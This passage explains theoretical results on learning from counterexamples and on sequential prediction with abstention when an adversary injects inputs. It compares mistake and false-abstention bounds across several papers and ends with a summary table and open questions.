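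Głuch and Urbanke, in *Exponential Separation between Two Learning Models and Adversarial Robustness* (2021), studied the random kind. Whenever their learner proposes a classifier, it receives a counterexample drawn from P restricted to the classifier's error region. This has the same effect as drawing ordinary inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. They proved that the number of counterexamples needed for an ordinary error of ε is of order

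(d + log(1/δ)) · log⁹(1/ε).

From ordinary labelled examples, a learner can need on the order of d/ε.

The learner tries to halve its error repeatedly. From a number of counterexamples proportional to d, it can find a rule that is right on at least half of the error region, as measured by P. Using this rule inside the error region and the old classifier everywhere else would halve the error, but the learner does not know where the error region is. Głuch and Urbanke therefore combine many rules in a vote. To stop later rules from spoiling answers that are already right, the learner sometimes proposes the vote with some answers reversed. The counterexamples it gets back then include inputs that the real vote labels correctly, and it trains the next rule on those too. A cap on the size of each majority keeps wrong answers from gaining majorities too large for later rules to overturn.

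Because the logarithm is raised to the ninth power, the saving is only theoretical at ordinary error rates. For ε = 0.1%, log⁹(1/ε) is about a billion, while 1/ε is 1,000. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller only when ε is below about one in two quadrillion.

In *Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the paper, Głuch and Urbanke (2021) consider an adversary who sends the same mistake every time easy to stop, because the defender can mark that input as suspicious. The adversary would then add small random changes, the defender would learn to recognize those, and an arms race would follow. To avoid this, they define a strong adversary as one whose inputs have the same distribution as random counterexamples. They prove that, with probability 2/3, either the learner reaches error ε or the adversary's inputs at some point do not have that distribution.

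An adversary who repeats one input falls under the second alternative immediately, so the theorem gives no guarantee against repetition. Głuch and Urbanke hope a defender could detect such an adversary from the pattern in its inputs, but they do not prove this is possible in general.

### Abstaining when an adversary adds inputs

Goel and colleagues combined corrections with abstention. An adversary first fixes a target f in C and a distribution P. In each of T rounds, the learner receives either an ordinary input drawn from P or an injected input that the adversary chooses freely. The adversary must decide whether to inject before seeing the ordinary draw. The learner answers 0 or 1 or abstains, and then sees the correct label, but is never told which inputs were injected. Every mistake counts against it, while an abstention counts only if the input was ordinary, which is called a false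 abstention.

The adversary may inject any number of inputs, so a learner can succeed while abstaining on most of what it receives. This works for the processor, which does no worse than ordinary execution when it doesn't guess on a hostile program. It works less well for a website if a person has to check every picture the classifier abstains on.

For thresholds, the cautious rule from the section on abstention already works. It never makes a mistake, and injected inputs can only shrink the disagreement region because their labels are correct. By the earlier argument, the rule falsely abstains on the i-th ordinary input with probability at most 2/i. Over a million rounds, the expected number of false abstentions is therefore at most about 28.

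For intervals, the cautious rule still fails until it has been given an input labelled 1. Goel and colleagues relate this to the star number, the largest s for which there are s inputs and a rule in C such that, for each input, another rule in C differs from the first on that input and agrees with it on the rest. The star number is 2 for thresholds and infinite for intervals. The cautious rule can guarantee a falling share of false abstentions for every P only if the star number is finite.

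Corrections help because the learner can use what a mistake teaches it to avoid later ones. For intervals, it can answer 0 until it gets an input wrong. That mistake reveals a point inside the target, and after that the learner can follow the cautious rule. At most four of the first i ordinary inputs can then lead to an abstention, so over a million rounds the learner makes at most one mistake and about 53 false abstentions.

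### A learner that knows the ordinary distribution

For a general class, the learner needs a way to decide when a mistake would be informative enough. Goel and colleagues first assumed that the learner is given P. Let V be the set of rules still possible, and let ρ_k(V) be the probability that V shatters k fresh draws from P. When k = 1, this is the probability of the disagreement region. The learner starts with k = d and abstains if ρ_k would stay large whichever label were correct. Otherwise it predicts the label that would leave ρ_k larger if correct, so a mistake reduces ρ_k by a constant factor. Once ρ_k is tiny, the learner moves on to k − 1. The number of mistakes at each k is at most proportional to k log T, which gives a total bound proportional to d² log T. The expected number of false abstentions is at most 6d. Goel and colleagues conjectured that the mistake bound's dependence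 on d should be linear.

Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, proved this by following all values of k at once. They define the weighted shattering potential

Θ(V) = 1 + β·ρ₁(V) + β²·ρ₂(V) + … + β^d·ρ_d(V),

where β is a number that the learner chooses. For each input, the learner calculates what Θ would be if the label were 0 and what it would be if the label were 1. If both values exceed three quarters of the current Θ, it abstains. Otherwise it gives the label with the larger value. After a mistake, it discards the rules that gave the wrong label.

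A mistake means that the correct label was the one with the smaller value, so Θ falls by at least a quarter. It starts no higher than (1 + β)^d and never falls below 1, because the target always remains possible. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

d · ln(1 + β) / ln(4/3).

Blanchard and colleagues also show that the expected number of false abstentions is at most 2T/β. For d = 1 and a million rounds, setting β to a million gives at most 48 mistakes and at most two expected false abstentions. The limit on mistakes holds in every run, even if the adversary adapts its inputs to everything that has happened.

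The case d = 1 also shows why false abstentions are rare. Here Θ is 1 plus β times the probability of the disagreement region. Part of this region would remain in doubt if the current input had the label 0, and part if it had the label 1. These two parts cannot overlap, because an input in both would form a shattered pair with the current one. The values of Θ that would result from the two labels therefore add up to at most Θ + 1. If each is above three quarters of Θ, then Θ must be below 2, so the disagreement region has a probability below one in a million and an ordinary input rarely lands in it. The learner abstains only when the region is this small. Otherwise it predicts, because a mistake would eliminate much of the region.

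For larger d, the learner abstains only when an input extends unusually many shattered sets by one element. Sets with k + 1 elements have β times the weight of sets with k elements, so if β is large, an ordinary input seldom does this. For d = 10 and a million rounds, the new method lowers the limit on mistakes from about 1,400 to 480 and the limit on false abstentions from about 60 to two.

These figures are for a learner that knows P exactly. Edelman and Goel (2026) point out in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that estimating the necessary probabilities in the obvious way would take a number of samples that grows as T raised to a power proportional to d.

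### The price of not knowing the distribution

A learner that doesn't know P has only the inputs it has received and can't tell which were ordinary. Edelman and Goel proved in February 2026 that this makes a large difference even when d = 1.

The example uses a tree in which, for a game of a million rounds, every node has 1,000 children. Each rule in the class labels the nodes on one path from the top to the bottom 1 and all others 0. The VC dimension is 1 because no two nodes can receive all four combinations of labels. If no path contains both nodes, no rule labels both 1. If a path does contain both, any rule that labels the lower one 1 also labels the upper one 1.

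The rounds are divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 rounds each. In the first block, every input is a random child of the top node. Exactly one of the top node's children has the label 1, and the inputs in the second block are random children of that node. Later blocks continue down the target's path in the same way. One block, chosen at random, is ordinary, and P is the distribution of its inputs. The adversary injects all the other inputs, but what the learner sees doesn't depend on which block is ordinary.

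Suppose a new child appears before the learner has seen the one labelled 1. If the learner answers 0, it is wrong with probability at least 1 in 1,000. If it abstains, the abstention counts only if this is the ordinary block, which also has probability 1 in 1,000. This situation arises about 430 times per block on average, so even the best learner that doesn't know P can expect about 430 mistakes and false abstentions in total over the 1,000 blocks. A learner that knows P can tell that the inputs in the other 999 blocks did not come from P. It abstains on all of them, none of those abstentions count, and it makes at most one mistake in the ordinary block.

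In general, the construction forces a total of order √T. For d = 1, Goel and colleagues had already found a learner whose total is of order √(T log T), so little room for improvement remained. It was much less clear how much room remained for larger d.

### Counting instead of estimating

A learner that doesn't know P could estimate the probability of the disagreement region from its history. For each past input, it would ignore the label and check whether the other labeled inputs determine that label. If all the inputs are ordinary, the share whose labels are not determined is a good estimate.

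An adversary can make this estimate too low by repeating one input. Suppose a threshold learner has seen 100 ordinary inputs, and for two of them, the label can't be determined from the other 99 examples, so the estimate is 2%. The adversary then injects 900 copies of one of the other 98 inputs. Each copy's label can be determined from the rest, so the estimate falls to 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%, although the disagreement region hasn't changed. The copies cause no mistakes directly, but they make the learner overconfident.

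In *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, also published in February, Yu and Blanchard (2026) dealt with the mixed history by combining many learners. Each learner treats a different selection of past inputs as ordinary, and at least one selection is correct. This gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension, provided the adversary is oblivious, meaning it fixes its injected inputs in advance. Leaving aside constants and logarithms, when d = 1 the guarantee allows a learner permitted 1,000 mistakes in a million rounds to make up to 100,000 false abstentions, while their lower bound rules out only guarantees below about 1,000.

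Blanchard and colleagues closed the gap later in 2026 by counting open labels instead of calculating their share. For d = 1, the simplest version of their potential is 1 + βm, where m is the number of past inputs whose labels are left open by the other past inputs. Adding copies of a settled input does not change m. The learner still uses the three-quarters test to decide whether to abstain or answer, but β is now small, for example 0.001.

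Each new input adds at most one to m, so the potential grows by at most 0.1% per round, while each mistake reduces it by at least a quarter. Offsetting one mistake takes about 288 rounds of growth. Since the potential starts at 1 and cannot fall below it, a million rounds allow at most about 3,460 mistakes.

The learner abstains only if the current label is open and m is at most about 1,000. Because the adversary is oblivious, every order of the ordinary inputs is equally likely. The latest of i ordinary inputs is therefore one of these 1,000 or so with probability at most about 1,000/i. Over a million rounds, this adds up to at most about 8,000 false abstentions on average. The full method gives older inputs more weight, which removes a logarithmic factor from the bound on false abstentions.

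The table leaves out constants and logarithms, except the log T in the first two rows. The learner chooses the number a between 0 and 1, or between 0 and 1/3 for Yu and Blanchard.

| Result | Does the learner know P? | Adversary | Mistakes | False abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues | yes | adaptive | d² log T | d |
| Blanchard and colleagues | yes | adaptive | d log T | 2 |
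| Goel and colleagues, d = 1 | no | adaptive | √T | √T |
| Edelman and Goel, linear rules in the plane | no | adaptive | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Yu and Blanchard | no | oblivious | T^(3a) | d² T^(1−a) |
| Blanchard and colleagues | no | oblivious | T^a | d T^(1−a) |

No learner can improve on the last row by more than a constant factor for every class. Blanchard and colleagues prove this by placing several copies of the tree example side by side. If a learner's expected number of false abstentions is below the order of dT^(1−a), some oblivious adversary can force it to make on the order of T^a mistakes. When the two numbers are equal, each is of order √(dT).

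All of this assumes that someone supplies the correct label after every round. A website that blocks a doubtful picture without checking it never finds out whether the picture was explicit. Blanchard and colleagues also cover the case where the learner sees no label after it abstains. Their method for this case discards rules only after mistakes and periodically starts again with the whole class. It achieves nearly the same bounds against oblivious adversaries. The learner must still find out about every mistake, so someone must check the pictures that the classifier lets through.

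### Adaptive adversaries

An adaptive adversary chooses each injected input after seeing the earlier inputs and the learner's answers. If the learner knows P, the bounds above already cover this case. If it doesn't, the counting argument fails because the latest ordinary input is no longer interchangeable with the earlier ones: the adversary would have injected different inputs if the ordinary ones had come in a different order.

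Yu and Blanchard avoid this for classes with a finite reduction dimension. A limited number of known labels can narrow down the class in different ways, each of which leaves a set of possible labellings of n fixed inputs. The reduction dimension is finite if the number of different sets grows only polynomially with n. For linear rules in p dimensions, which have this property, Blanchard and colleagues obtain on the order of T^a + p⁵ log⁵ T mistakes and p⁵ T^(1−a) log⁵ T false abstentions.

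The bound's dependence on T is nearly the best possible, but the other factors are very large. For p = 2 and a million rounds, p⁵ log⁵ T is about 16 million, so the bound is uninformative until the game is much longer. Edelman and Goel's bound for linear rules in the plane grows faster with T but has fewer logarithmic factors. Their method searches for small groups of past inputs that guarantee progress if the learner's next answer is wrong, whatever else the adversary has injected.

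Against an adaptive adversary, nobody has shown whether a learner that does not know P can keep both losses growing more slowly than T for every class of finite VC dimension. Yu and Blanchard pose this question, and Blanchard and colleagues list it as still open. The known lower bounds all use oblivious adversaries, so it is also unclear whether adaptive ones can force more errors. Edelman and Goel ask how much it would help to give the learner inputs known to be ordinary, which would give it partial knowledge of P. Even where the bounds are tight, the methods may be impractical, because computing the weighted shattering potential typically takes time exponential in d.
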